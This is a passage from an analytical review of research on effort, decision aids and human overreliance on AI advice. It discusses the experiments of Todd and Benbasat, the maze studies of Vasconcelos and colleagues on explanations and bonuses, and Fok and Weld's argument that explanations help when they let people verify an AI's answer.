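That comparison equalises time but not mental effort, so the experimenters would also need to vary how hard the answers are to check. If people weigh effort against benefit, the same interruption should help most where checking is easy and do little where it remains hard. De Jong reports a similar pattern in the experiments on partial explanations, where people engaged with the intervention when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. He considers this consistent with weighing effort against benefit. The evidence is not decisive, because people who cannot solve a problem may fail to correct the AI however hard they think.

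## Decision aids and mental effort: the experiments of Todd and Benbasat

The idea that people weigh effort against benefit when they use a decision aid is decades older than the experiments on machine-learning explanations. It grew out of research on why the same person will study every detail before one choice and use a rough rule for another. In 1978 Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed that people choose a decision strategy, or procedure for deciding, by comparing its likely benefit with the time, effort and sometimes money it requires. Payne, Bettman and Johnson developed the idea over many studies. In a 1993 book they described the choice of strategy as a compromise between being accurate and saving effort, a view called the effort-accuracy framework.

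### Trading accuracy against effort

Working from an early version of Beach and Mitchell's proposal, Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1977), in *A Mechanism for Decision Strategy Selection and Some Implications*, expressed it mathematically. For each strategy a person knows,

net gain = P × (payoff if right) + (1 − P) × (payoff if wrong) − cost of the strategy,

where P is the person's own estimate of the chance that the strategy will lead to the right decision. The person uses the strategy with the highest net gain. More thorough strategies usually seem more likely to succeed, but they also cost more, and the cost probably climbs faster and faster as the strategies become more complex.

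Suppose someone thinks a thorough strategy has a 90% chance of success and a quick one 70%. If a right decision pays $1,000 and a wrong one nothing, the thorough strategy raises the person's expected pay by $200, so the person should use it if $200 seems worth the extra work. Now suppose the person gets a $500 salary regardless and another $500 for being right. A right decision still pays $1,000 in total, but the thorough strategy raises expected pay by only $100. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach compared these two payment plans and concluded that an employer who wants careful decisions should prefer the first.

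Tiredness has the opposite effect from a bonus, because it makes every strategy more effortful and so pushes people towards simple ones. A deadline rules out the slowest strategies. If a person already wants to be more thorough than the deadline allows, a larger bonus will not change their strategy.

Christensen-Szalanski and Beach thought that people roughly weigh effort against benefits, without consciously doing these sums. This makes the framework plausible but hard to test. Unless researchers measure effort separately, a theorist can always say that someone who decided quickly found the thorough strategy too much effort, and that someone who decided slowly found it worthwhile.

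### Counting the steps in choosing an apartment

One way to measure effort is to count the mental steps a strategy requires. Suppose someone has to choose among four apartments, each rated from 2 (poor) to 7 (excellent) on rent, commute and size.

| | Rent | Commute | Size | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5 | 3 | 2 | |
| Lowest acceptable rating | 5 | 5 | 3 | |
| Apartment A | 4 | 7 | 6 | 53 |
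| Apartment B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 61 |
| Apartment C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 44 |
| Apartment D | 6 | 5 | 3 | 51 |

The person calculates the weighted score by multiplying each rating by the attribute's importance and adding the results. Apartment B has the highest score, 61. This strategy is compensatory, which means an apartment's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

Elimination by aspects takes one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, and drops every apartment that doesn't meet the cutoff for it. Here A and C fail on rent, and B then fails on commute. That leaves D, which has only the third-highest weighted score.

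In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) set out rules for counting the steps in such strategies. Their rules give these totals for the four apartments.

| Step | Weighted score | Elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | 24 | 13 |
| Multiply | 12 | 0 |
| Add | 8 | 0 |
| Compare two numbers | 3 | 9 |
| Drop an apartment or attribute | 0 | 4 |
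| Total | 47 | 26 |

The weighted score takes 24 readings because the person looks up the importance of an attribute again for each of the twelve ratings. Elimination needs no arithmetic and skips the ratings of apartments that have already failed. It would be even quicker if the person insisted on a rating of 7 for rent, because only B would remain after the first attribute, after 17 steps. Elimination would then pick the same apartment as the weighted score with about a third of the work.

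Bettman and colleagues tested whether such counts reflect real effort. They trained seven adults in six strategies and had them use each one for 20 choices among job candidates. The computer showed each number only when the participant moved the mouse to it, and only in the order the strategy required, so the researchers knew which steps people took. With four candidates and three attributes, people took 47.8 seconds on average to choose by weighted score and 17.6 seconds by elimination. With six candidates and four attributes, the averages were 154.5 and 31.0 seconds.

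The type of step mattered as well as the number of steps. A multiplication took an estimated 2.2 seconds, reading a number 1.2 seconds and an addition 0.8 seconds. A model that gave each type of step its own duration explained 84% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for a model that counted only the numbers people read. It also explained 59% of the variation in the effort people reported.

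The experiment gives good evidence that step counts can predict effort when people follow a set procedure, but weaker evidence that they can do so when people can see all the information at once and decide in their own way. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, reviewed their own experiments and questioned whether compensatory strategies take more mental effort than shortcuts. If they often don't, step counts may exaggerate how much effort a shortcut saves.

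In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, Johnson and Payne used computer simulations to estimate both the effort and the accuracy of different strategies for making risky choices. Bettman and colleagues report that in later simulations, some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of a full calculation with much less effort, but none did well in every situation. When researchers changed the options or added time pressure in experiments, people changed strategies much as the simulations predicted.

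### What people did with a computer's help

A computer can take over many of these steps. Researchers who studied decision support systems, programs that help people such as managers with information and calculations, had long assumed that users would use the extra computing power to analyze problems more deeply and so make better decisions. Experiments often failed to confirm this. In *The effect of computerized decision aids on decision time and decision quality* (1991), for example, a system neither saved time nor improved decisions, and the analysis suggested that some participants were reluctant to use the computer.

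Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat, who studied information systems at the University of British Columbia, suspected instead that people used decision aids to do less work themselves. Todd tested this against the traditional assumption in three experiments for his 1988 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*. He and Benbasat published the experiments in 1991.

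The participants had to choose one option from a list, such as an apartment. Taylor reports in *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy* that they were told to choose as if for themselves. Some had a decision aid on a computer and others worked without one. Todd and Benbasat (1991) explain in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids* that the aids gave varying support for the effort of processing information, remembering it and keeping track of it. In choosing an apartment, this effort would include working out one apartment's score, remembering it while working out the next, and knowing which apartments haven't been ruled out.

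Different strategies can lead people to choose the same apartment, so Todd asked participants to think aloud as they worked and used the recordings to identify their strategies. For example, someone who goes down the list dropping every apartment that costs too much is eliminating by aspects, while someone who checks one apartment's rent, commute and size against minimum standards before turning to the next is using a conjunctive strategy. The recordings also provide a measure of how much information people use.

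In the first experiment, participants chose among five or ten options, and those with the aid used different strategies from those without it. The result was stronger in the second experiment, which had ten or twenty options. Almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while the people without it used a conjunctive strategy. The aid moved people from one shortcut to another, but it did not significantly change how much information they processed in either experiment.

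These results could mean that people prefer to save effort, or that the aid did too little to make a thorough strategy practical. Todd designed the third experiment to separate the two explanations. He changed the aid to help less with elimination and more with an additive strategy, in which people compare options on each attribute and add up the differences. Participants adapted to the new aid, and there was evidence that they would use additive strategies once these became easy enough. This is the best evidence in the series that effort influences the choice of strategy, because Todd varied the effort directly and participants' behaviour changed in response.

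Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, found that people with a decision aid used no more information than people without one. *An experimental investigation of the relationship between decision makers, decision aids* (1993) reports that the aid did 25–40% of the information processing and that the total did not increase, so people with the aid did less of it themselves. The aid made more difference when there were more options.

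Both papers describe two think-aloud experiments much like the first two in Todd's thesis and probably draw on the same data, so they add detail more than independent confirmation. Think-aloud studies also tend to be small, because researchers must transcribe and classify everything participants say, and a small study can miss a modest increase in the use of information. The evidence that strategies changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the amount of information used did not.

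### When a decision aid should improve decisions

From these and several later experiments, Todd and Benbasat arrived at what they called their central proposition, that if a decision aid makes a more accurate strategy at least as easy as a simpler but less accurate one, people should adopt the more accurate one and make better decisions.

The apartment example shows why the difference in effort between strategies matters more than the total effort saved. If a program calculates the weighted scores, the user only enters the importance of three attributes and reads off the winner. This is hardly more work than entering minimum ratings for rent and commute, whereas by hand the weighted score took 21 more steps than elimination. A program that can only filter apartments by minimum ratings also saves a lot of work, but only for elimination. People who would have calculated the scores by hand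 may now filter instead and choose D.

In *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection* (1999), Todd and Benbasat turned this reasoning into guidance for designers. A system can limit the available strategies, or it can leave the choice open and steer people towards a better one. Todd and Benbasat attribute the influence of such features on behaviour to changes in the effort involved.

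Financial incentives affect the benefit of a strategy rather than the effort it takes. On Beach and Mitchell's account, a bonus for a right decision should make people more thorough if they believe the thorough strategy is more accurate and can carry it out. An experimenter can pay such a bonus only where there is a right answer, and there is no obvious one when people choose an apartment to suit themselves.

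### Does quality matter only as a tie-breaker?

Todd and Benbasat sometimes made a stronger claim, that they expected people to prefer the more accurate strategy only when it took no more effort than the shortcut. Taylor objects that accuracy would then matter only as a tie-breaker, whereas in the effort-accuracy framework, people will accept some extra effort for a better decision.

The two views lead to different predictions. Suppose the accurate strategy has a benefit of 10 and takes 8 units of effort, while the shortcut has a benefit of 6 and takes 2. The net gains are 2 and 4, so people take the shortcut. If an aid reduces the effort of the accurate strategy to 5, its net gain rises to 5. People who trade effort against accuracy will then switch, even though the accurate strategy still takes more than twice as much effort as the shortcut, but those who use accuracy only as a tie-breaker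 won't switch until the accurate strategy takes 2 units of effort.

Chu and Spires (2000) defend the trade-off and argue that reducing effort is not enough to change people's strategies, because people also consider how good a decision each strategy will produce. Taylor reports that Chu and Spires found an aid could lead people to put in more effort than the less accurate strategy would have required. Their model also fitted Todd and Benbasat's 1994 results better than the original model did.

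Taylor cites two older experiments in support of the same view. In 1979, Bettman and Zins gave consumers information in an inconvenient format, and the consumers took longer but were just as accurate. However, they had been told which strategy to use, so they could not switch to an easier one. Jarvenpaa found in 1989 that people choosing a restaurant site also spent more time to keep their accuracy acceptable.

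Taylor also criticises how Todd and Benbasat measured decision quality. They compared each choice with the one a weighted score would have produced, although they had asked people to follow their own preferences. A person who can't pay more than a certain rent is not making a mistake by ruling out every apartment above it. In a 1975 study by Wright, people considered the conjunctive strategy more likely than other strategies to find the best option. Some of Todd and Benbasat's participants may likewise have chosen a shortcut because they thought it was both easier and more accurate.

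This criticism is serious for any claim about the quality of the decisions. It matters less for the claim about effort, because participants in the third experiment adapted when the aid changed, and the change gave them no obvious reason to revise their views about which strategy was most accurate. The later experiments on machine-learning predictions mostly avoid the problem by using tasks with a known right answer.

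### Explanations from expert systems

Benbasat also applied the reasoning about effort to explanations. Expert systems, which give advice based on specialists' knowledge, can often explain their conclusions. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed experiments on explanations, mainly those given by expert systems. They concluded that users will not consult an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. In cost-benefit terms, people consult an explanation only when they expect its benefit to exceed the effort.

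According to the review, users want an explanation when something about the advice looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. In other situations, an explanation may offer them too little to justify even a small effort. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, and otherwise putting them behind a link. They also advise designers to explain the particular case instead of giving general information.

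Another of their recommendations is harder to reconcile with appropriate reliance. They advise designers to justify advice using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which an argument gives evidence for a claim and explains why the evidence supports it. They expected such explanations to be more persuasive and to increase trust, agreement and acceptance. But a persuasive justification for wrong advice can increase overreliance, as it did on the law-school questions.

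When a system shows an explanation automatically, the user doesn't have to ask for it but still has to read it and work out whether it supports the advice. In most experiments on machine-learning predictions, the explanation is already on the screen, so the remaining effort is mainly the time and thought needed to find out whether the AI is right.

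## The maze experiments: do people weigh the cost of checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues applied the older reasoning about decision aids to AI explanations. They suspected that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they ran five studies with 731 online workers. They used mazes because they could vary both how hard the problem was and how hard the explanation was to check.

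### Two strategies and five predictions

In the cost-benefit account, a person with AI advice can engage with the task or rely on the AI. Engaging means either solving the problem alone or checking the AI's answer, using an explanation if there is one. It takes effort but can catch mistakes. Relying means accepting the answer unchecked, which takes almost no effort but lets every mistake through. People compare the costs and benefits of the two strategies, mostly without being aware of it, and use the one that seems better overall. They can also combine the two, for example by checking half of a path and then giving up.

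The researchers derived five predictions:

1. The harder the task, the more an explanation reduces overreliance compared with a prediction alone.
2. The easier an explanation is to understand, the less people over-rely.
3. The more a right answer pays, the less people over-rely.
4. The harder the task, the more people value an explanation.
5. The easier an explanation is to understand, the more people value it.

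A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that accepting the AI's answer gives a person an 80% chance of being right, and that checking raises this to 95%. Then

value of checking = bonus for a right answer × (0.95 − 0.80).

Checking is worth 7.5 cents when the bonus is 50 cents, and 0.15 cents when the bonus is 1 cent. Checking is worthwhile only if the person values the effort it takes at less than that. Most of the maze studies paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 7.5 cents pays for about 22 seconds of work and 0.15 cents for less than half a second.

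The next table adds some invented effort costs.

| Maze and explanation | Effort of checking | Worth it for a 50-cent bonus? | Worth it for a 1-cent bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, no explanation | 1 cent | Yes | No |
| Easy, path highlighted | 0.5 cents | Yes | No |
| Hard, no explanation | 12 cents | No | No |
| Hard, path in words | 10 cents | No | No |
| Hard, path highlighted | 3 cents | Yes | No |

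Every explanation here saves some effort, but only the highlighted path in the hard maze changes what the person should do. In the easy maze the person would have checked anyway, and in the hard maze a path described in words doesn't save enough effort. An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking worth the effort for someone who would otherwise not have checked.

The calculation also implies two limits on the predictions. If a maze were so large that following even a highlighted path took more than 7.5 cents' worth of effort, the explanation would again stop helping. And if the AI were right 99% of the time, checking could raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, which would be worth no more than half a cent even with the larger bonus.

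### Four exits and a path through a wall

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, but a path led to only one of them. The AI suggested an exit, and the participant chose one. Someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in a task with two options, so agreement is better evidence that the person relied on the AI.

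The easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. Six online workers tried the candidate mazes without help. The researchers dropped any easy maze that at least one of the six got wrong, and any medium or hard maze that all six solved.

The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its suggestions so that 80% were right, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Its explanations came in two main forms. One highlighted the path from the start to the suggested exit, and the other listed the moves beside the maze (for example, "left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Anyone who followed it to the end could see the mistake, whereas following the arguments for wrong law-school answers in the experiment of Bansal and colleagues did not reliably reveal the mistake.

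Participants practised alone and then with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right. They received no feedback on the test mazes, because seeing the AI fail might have changed how much they trusted it. People with easy or medium mazes did 30 test mazes, and the AI was wrong on six. People with hard mazes did 15, so each saw about three wrong suggestions.

### Harder mazes and harder explanations

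In the first study, 170 people saw only predictions and another 170 saw predictions with highlighted paths. Half of each group did easy and medium mazes, and the other half did hard ones. For the second study, the researchers recruited 170 more people, gave them written paths, and compared them with the first study's highlighted-path group. This comparison is slightly weaker than assigning everyone at random at the same time, because the new recruits may have differed from the earlier ones.

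The table gives the main estimates from these two studies and from a later one on bonuses. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion are the number of wrong suggestions accepted divided by the number rejected. Vasconcelos and colleagues called a difference notable if its 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true value, excluded zero.

| Higher overreliance expected with | Compared with | Mazes | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by |
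|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes | Easy mazes | No explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| Prediction only | Highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Prediction only | Highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Prediction only | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Written path | Highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written path | Highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
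| 1-cent bonus | 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| Prediction only | Highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

The coefficients in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the first study, imply that in hard mazes a typical participant accepted about 67% of the wrong suggestions without an explanation and 27% with a highlighted path. For medium mazes the figures are about 20% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. For easy mazes both are below 1%.

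The result for hard mazes is strong evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance without anything forcing people to think first. The effect was large, the researchers had preregistered the prediction, and the bonus study found the effect again with new participants.

The result for easy mazes is less informative. The researchers predicted that highlights would make no difference there and counted the prediction as confirmed. But people accepted almost no wrong suggestions even without an explanation, so there was little for highlights to reduce. The interval is also wide, and although it includes zero, it does not rule out a difference.

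Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this result as a replication of earlier experiments in which explanations had not helped. But in many of those experiments, people accepted plenty of wrong answers. The written paths in hard mazes are a closer match. People over-relied about as much with them as without any explanation, because following fifty rows of directions is probably not much easier than solving the maze. This reproduced the condition that, according to the cost-benefit account, caused the earlier explanations to fail.

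An exploratory analysis found no difference, at any level of difficulty, in how many wrong suggestions people accepted with and without written paths. If any explanation made people trust the AI more, those with written paths should have accepted more. This counts against a large effect of that kind in mazes, but the analysis could have missed a small one.

There was weaker support for the prediction that explanations make less difference to people who enjoy effortful thinking, because they should mind the work of checking less. The estimate for hard mazes was in the predicted direction, but its interval ran from −0.76 to 1.49, which includes zero. The researchers suggest that hard mazes may have been too much even for people who like thinking. An exploratory analysis found the expected pattern in medium mazes, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

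Highlights also raised accuracy in hard mazes, again in an exploratory analysis. The AI was wrong on 20% of the mazes, so the drop in overreliance from 67% to 27% could have raised accuracy by at most 0.20 × 40 = 8 percentage points, and only if everyone who rejected a wrong exit then found the right one. Any further gain would have to come from people accepting more correct suggestions, and the paper does not report that rate separately.

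### Making the mistake obvious

The third study tested whether a clear enough explanation could eliminate overreliance. It used only hard mazes and added two kinds of highlighting. In one, the path stopped where it hit a wall. In the other, the path continued beyond the wall but turned blue.

People who saw the blue paths accepted none of the wrong suggestions. People who saw the path stop accepted fewer than people with no explanation or a written one, but they did not reliably differ from people with ordinary highlights.

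This is weak evidence that overreliance can fall to zero. The study had no registered predictions. Only 16 people saw the interrupted paths and only 15 saw the blue ones, while the other 255 participants came from the first two studies. Fifteen people with three wrong suggestions each make about 45 decisions. If the true acceptance rate were 5% and the decisions were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance that no one accepted a wrong suggestion. The statistical model also could not handle a rate of zero, and gave intervals as wide as 5 to 154 on the log-odds scale.

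The blue paths made the explanation easier to check, but they also signalled errors directly, because the colour changed only when the AI was wrong and participants could learn this during practice. A system that can detect when its path has crossed a wall could withhold the answer or search for another one. The study supports the modest claim that people rarely accept an answer they know is wrong.

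### Paying people to be right

The fourth study changed the benefit of checking but kept the mazes the same. The researchers gave 114 people hard mazes, half with highlighted paths and half with predictions only. Each person earned a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other half, in random order. Everyone was offered both bonuses because people tend to judge a sum of money by comparing it with another.

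The larger bonus reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5. For example, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions with a 1-cent bonus would accept about 28% of them with a 50-cent bonus. Highlighting the path reduced the odds by a factor of about 12, a larger effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold.

Vasconcelos regards the bonus as a stand-in for other benefits. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), she says that intrinsic satisfaction or more engaging tasks, for example, might motivate people where bonuses are impractical. The experiment did not test whether these would have the same effect as money.

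Some effects of AI advice may also persist when people have money at stake. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for correct answers. The size of this effect did not reliably differ between people with and without money at stake (p = 0.31).

How much a bonus helps probably also depends on whether extra effort leads to better answers on the task. Careful tracing will show whether a path crosses a wall, but a long search may leave a factual claim in doubt. If checking raised accuracy from 80% to only 82%, a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer would make checking worth just 1 cent on average.

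### The price of an explanation

The last study tested whether people value explanations more when the explanations save more work. It adapted effort discounting, a method that measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort.

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, developed the method with a memory task. Participants watched letters appear one at a time and had to say whether each matched the letter a certain number of places back, which is easy for one place and hard for four. After practising every level, they chose between repeating a hard level for $2 and the easiest level for $1. The offer for the easiest level then rose by 50 cents if they had chosen the hard level and fell by 50 cents if they had chosen the easiest. Each later change was half the size of the previous one. After six choices, the offer was close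 to the amount at which the participant found both options equally attractive.

On average, young adults found $2 for the four-back level and 98 cents for the easiest level equally attractive. They would therefore give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task, while older adults would give up $1.60.

In the maze version, participants first practised with the AI and its explanations, and the procedure then went as follows:

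1. The person chose between a maze with a prediction only, for 100 credits, and a maze with a prediction and an explanation, for 50 credits.
2. If the person chose the explanation, the next offer for it was meant to fall. If the person chose the prediction alone, the offer rose.
3. After five choices, the researchers took the final offer as the point of indifference. An offer of 75 credits, for instance, meant that the explanation was worth 25 credits to that person.

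Half of the study's 76 participants used highlighted paths as explanations in both easy and medium mazes, and gave up about 17 more credits for them in the medium mazes (95% interval 5 to 29). The other half used both highlighted and written paths in medium mazes, and gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted ones (95% interval 10 to 28). The coefficients in the workshop paper imply averages of 27 credits for medium mazes and 10 for easy ones in the first group, and 25 for highlighted paths and 7 for written ones in the second.

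Both results agree with the predictions, although the sums were small. A hundred credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes and 5 cents in easy ones, so people gave up less than 3 cents for a highlighted path. Because the exchange rates differed, the easy and medium mazes being compared differed in the money at stake as well as in difficulty.

The amounts themselves are less certain because of the rule for adjusting the offers. The paper describes it as a search that approaches the point of indifference, like the original method, but the printed formula does not do this. Someone who chooses the explanation twice in a row sees the offer fall from 50 to 25 credits and then rise to 37.5. Someone who chooses it every time ends at about 33 credits, so the method could never record a value above 67. This may be a misprint. If the experiment used the printed formula, the comparisons between conditions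 are still informative, but the amounts are not good estimates of what an explanation was worth.

A more basic problem is that the choices do not isolate effort. Participants earned credits only for right answers, so an explanation that improved their chances was worth giving up credits for even if it saved no work. Suppose it raised accuracy from 70% to 90%. A person who didn't mind effort would accept 78 credits for a right answer with the explanation instead of 100 without it, because 0.90 × 78 is about the same as 0.70 × 100. The difference of 22 credits is close to what participants gave up for highlighted paths.

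Westbrook and colleagues avoided much of this problem by paying for continued effort instead of performance. They also checked that people valued harder levels less even after accounting for errors and response times. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports that some people sometimes chose a harder task, especially for a larger reward, and that how much the harder task slowed them down predicted this effect. People may therefore prefer the easier option because they perform worse on the harder one, as well as because they dislike effort.

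However, only the fifth study had people choose between having an explanation and earning more. They gave up more for the explanations that should have saved the most work. This is evidence that they noticed the difference, whether they valued the saved effort, the better odds or both.

### Responding to costs without choosing a strategy

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Their experiments better support a weaker claim, that people over-rely less when mistakes are easier to find or right answers pay more. People can behave this way without weighing costs against benefits.

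Suppose everyone spends 20 seconds on each maze, regardless of difficulty or reward, and accepts the AI's suggestion if they have found nothing wrong by then. They would solve the easy mazes and so reject nearly all the wrong suggestions there. In a hard maze, 20 seconds might be enough to follow a highlighted path to the wall it crosses, but not to solve the maze or check a page of directions. These people would produce the main results of the first three studies without choosing a strategy.

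Response times could help separate the two explanations. A person who has decided to rely on the AI should accept its answer within a few seconds, while a person who tries to check the answer and fails should take much longer. The researchers did not report response times. They asked participants whether they had checked the AI's suggestions or always chosen them, but did not report how the responses differed between conditions. They measured acceptance of wrong answers and inferred engagement from that.

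The bonus study is the best evidence against this alternative, since people who spend a fixed amount of effort would not respond to money. Under the invented effort figures in the earlier table, a larger bonus should lead people to check hard mazes only if the path is highlighted, because checking without a highlighted path would still take too much effort. Real people differ in how much they mind effort, so the contrast would be less stark, but the bonus's effect should still depend on the explanation. The study had all four combinations of bonus and explanation, so it could have provided this sharper test, but the published models estimate the effect of each one separately.

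Even if people clearly respond to money, they may not choose well. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's help and paid some of them extra for right answers they reached on their own. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence, overreliance fell and performance improved. When it applied to every image, decisions did not improve, and some people pursued the bonus at the expense of performance.

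Payment also fails to explain much of the behaviour in the maze studies. In the first three studies a right answer earned nothing extra, so people had no financial reason to check. Yet those with highlighted paths rejected about 73% of the wrong suggestions in hard mazes. They must have had other reasons, such as interest, pride or a wish to do the job properly, and some participants described the mazes as enjoyable. The researchers acknowledge such rewards but did not measure them. If a theorist can infer both the effort and the benefit from what people did, the cost-benefit account will fit almost any result. Older research on decision strategies already had this weakness.

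The account also does not fully cover explanations that do harm. It explains why an explanation that is hard to check has no effect, but in two of the three tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The account can cover this result if the explanations made the AI seem more accurate, and so made checking seem less worthwhile. But this reasoning depends on trust, which the maze studies deliberately tried to hold constant.

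### Perfect explanations in an artificial task

The researchers acknowledge many of these limits. Their explanations were perfect in that each one accurately showed the route to the suggested exit, and if the exit was wrong, the line visibly passed through a wall. Real explanations can be unclear or misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate feature attribution shows only what influenced a prediction. If a word in a review is highlighted, the reader still has to judge whether the review is positive.

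The task was also artificial and the stakes were low, although Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the highlighted path to a chess program that recommends a move and shows the likely continuation. They expect high stakes to reduce reliance because right answers would matter more. They also point out that high-stakes work can make checking harder, citing clinicians who had no time to study explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

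In pilot studies, adding a progress bar, naming the AI, or telling people how many questions there were or how accurate the AI was also changed the results. The researchers chose the most neutral version of each feature. This makes comparisons within the studies easier to interpret, but leaves open how large the effects would be in a working system, which usually has a name and often displays its accuracy.

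They suggest that designers could make explanations more useful by making the task harder, though they say this will often be impractical. In their own data it would also be counterproductive. Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes to about 27%, but in easy mazes it was below 1% with no explanation at all. A large benefit from an explanation can simply mean that people do very badly without it.

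Before the maze studies, the researchers registered two studies with a more ordinary task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. None of the predicted effects came close to statistical significance, so the researchers stopped both studies early and did not report the values.

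The researchers attribute this result to the task, because people could skim five paragraphs for key words almost as easily as one. Of the participants given five paragraphs and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. The researchers had first expected explanations to add effort in easy tasks, but they revised their theory and decided that explanations just don't save any effort in those tasks.

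Both changes are reasonable and were disclosed, but the positive results come from a task chosen after another one had failed, and the researchers judged the Wikipedia task too easy only after seeing how people did it. A fairer test in ordinary work would measure how long people take to solve each problem and to check each explanation, and use those times to predict where explanations will help before anyone sees the AI's advice.

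## Explanations that can and cannot be checked in ordinary tasks

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. In their view, an explanation does not have to describe the model's reasoning accurately. For example, a highlighted path lets someone check the AI's answer to a maze without solving the maze themselves. Fok and Weld admit that their claim may sound obvious, but most researchers had instead designed explanations to show how a model reached its answer.

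### When checking is easier than solving

Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the proof of an answer to an NP-complete problem. One such problem is whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring that works may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. A maze is similar for a person, because the search runs into many dead ends while the check follows a single path.

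If people can check perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI chooses among 1,000 possible labels for a picture and is right only 10% of the time. Its users accept the right labels and work out the rest themselves, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h,

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the user's accuracy alone. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and someone who would be right 50% of the time reaches 55%. Both achieve complementary performance. The formula assumes that people do as well on the pictures the AI gets wrong as on the others.

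Most real checks are less complete. A path that crosses a wall is not a valid route, but another route might still lead to the same exit. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze in which the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A highlighted path to one exit does little to show that it is the nearest, because either of the others could be nearer. They expect that paths to all three exits would help, though they did not test this.

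### Why feature attributions usually fail

How easily a reader can verify an AI's answer from highlighted text depends on the question. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights those words in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. But if it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can confirm only that the reviewer liked the effects. The reviewer may still call the film terrible later on, so the reader has to read and judge the whole review, which was the original task.

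A feature attribution can therefore look reasonable when the answer is wrong. It can also look unreasonable when the answer is right, which may lead people to reject good advice. Someone who correctly suspects a mistake still has to solve the case from scratch. An explanation can reveal an obvious fault, as when an AI bases a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

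An accurate explanation of how a model works is not enough to let a reader check its predictions. The clear apartment model showed exactly how it calculated each price, but a reader could not tell from its $350,000 per bathroom what an apartment was really worth. A reader who knows the maths can check the answer to a maths problem by following each line of a worked solution, even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

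No explanation can settle some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Fok and Weld think the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not work for such questions. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the AI predicts that both will repay, and only one does. By the usual definition, a lender who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and over-relied once, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the lender relied on whoever was more likely to be right, the AI or the lender, given what was known at the time. This is fairer but harder to score, because the experimenter has to estimate how likely each was to be right.

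### Sorting the earlier experiments

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| | Complementary performance | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 3 | 21 |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered with an interactive AI. Of the 21 failures, 19 used feature attributions. The three results in the lower left come from the review and law-school experiments of Bansal and colleagues and from a study that explained image labels with similar pictures. Fok and Weld do not credit the explanations for these three results, because people also achieved complementary performance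 when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

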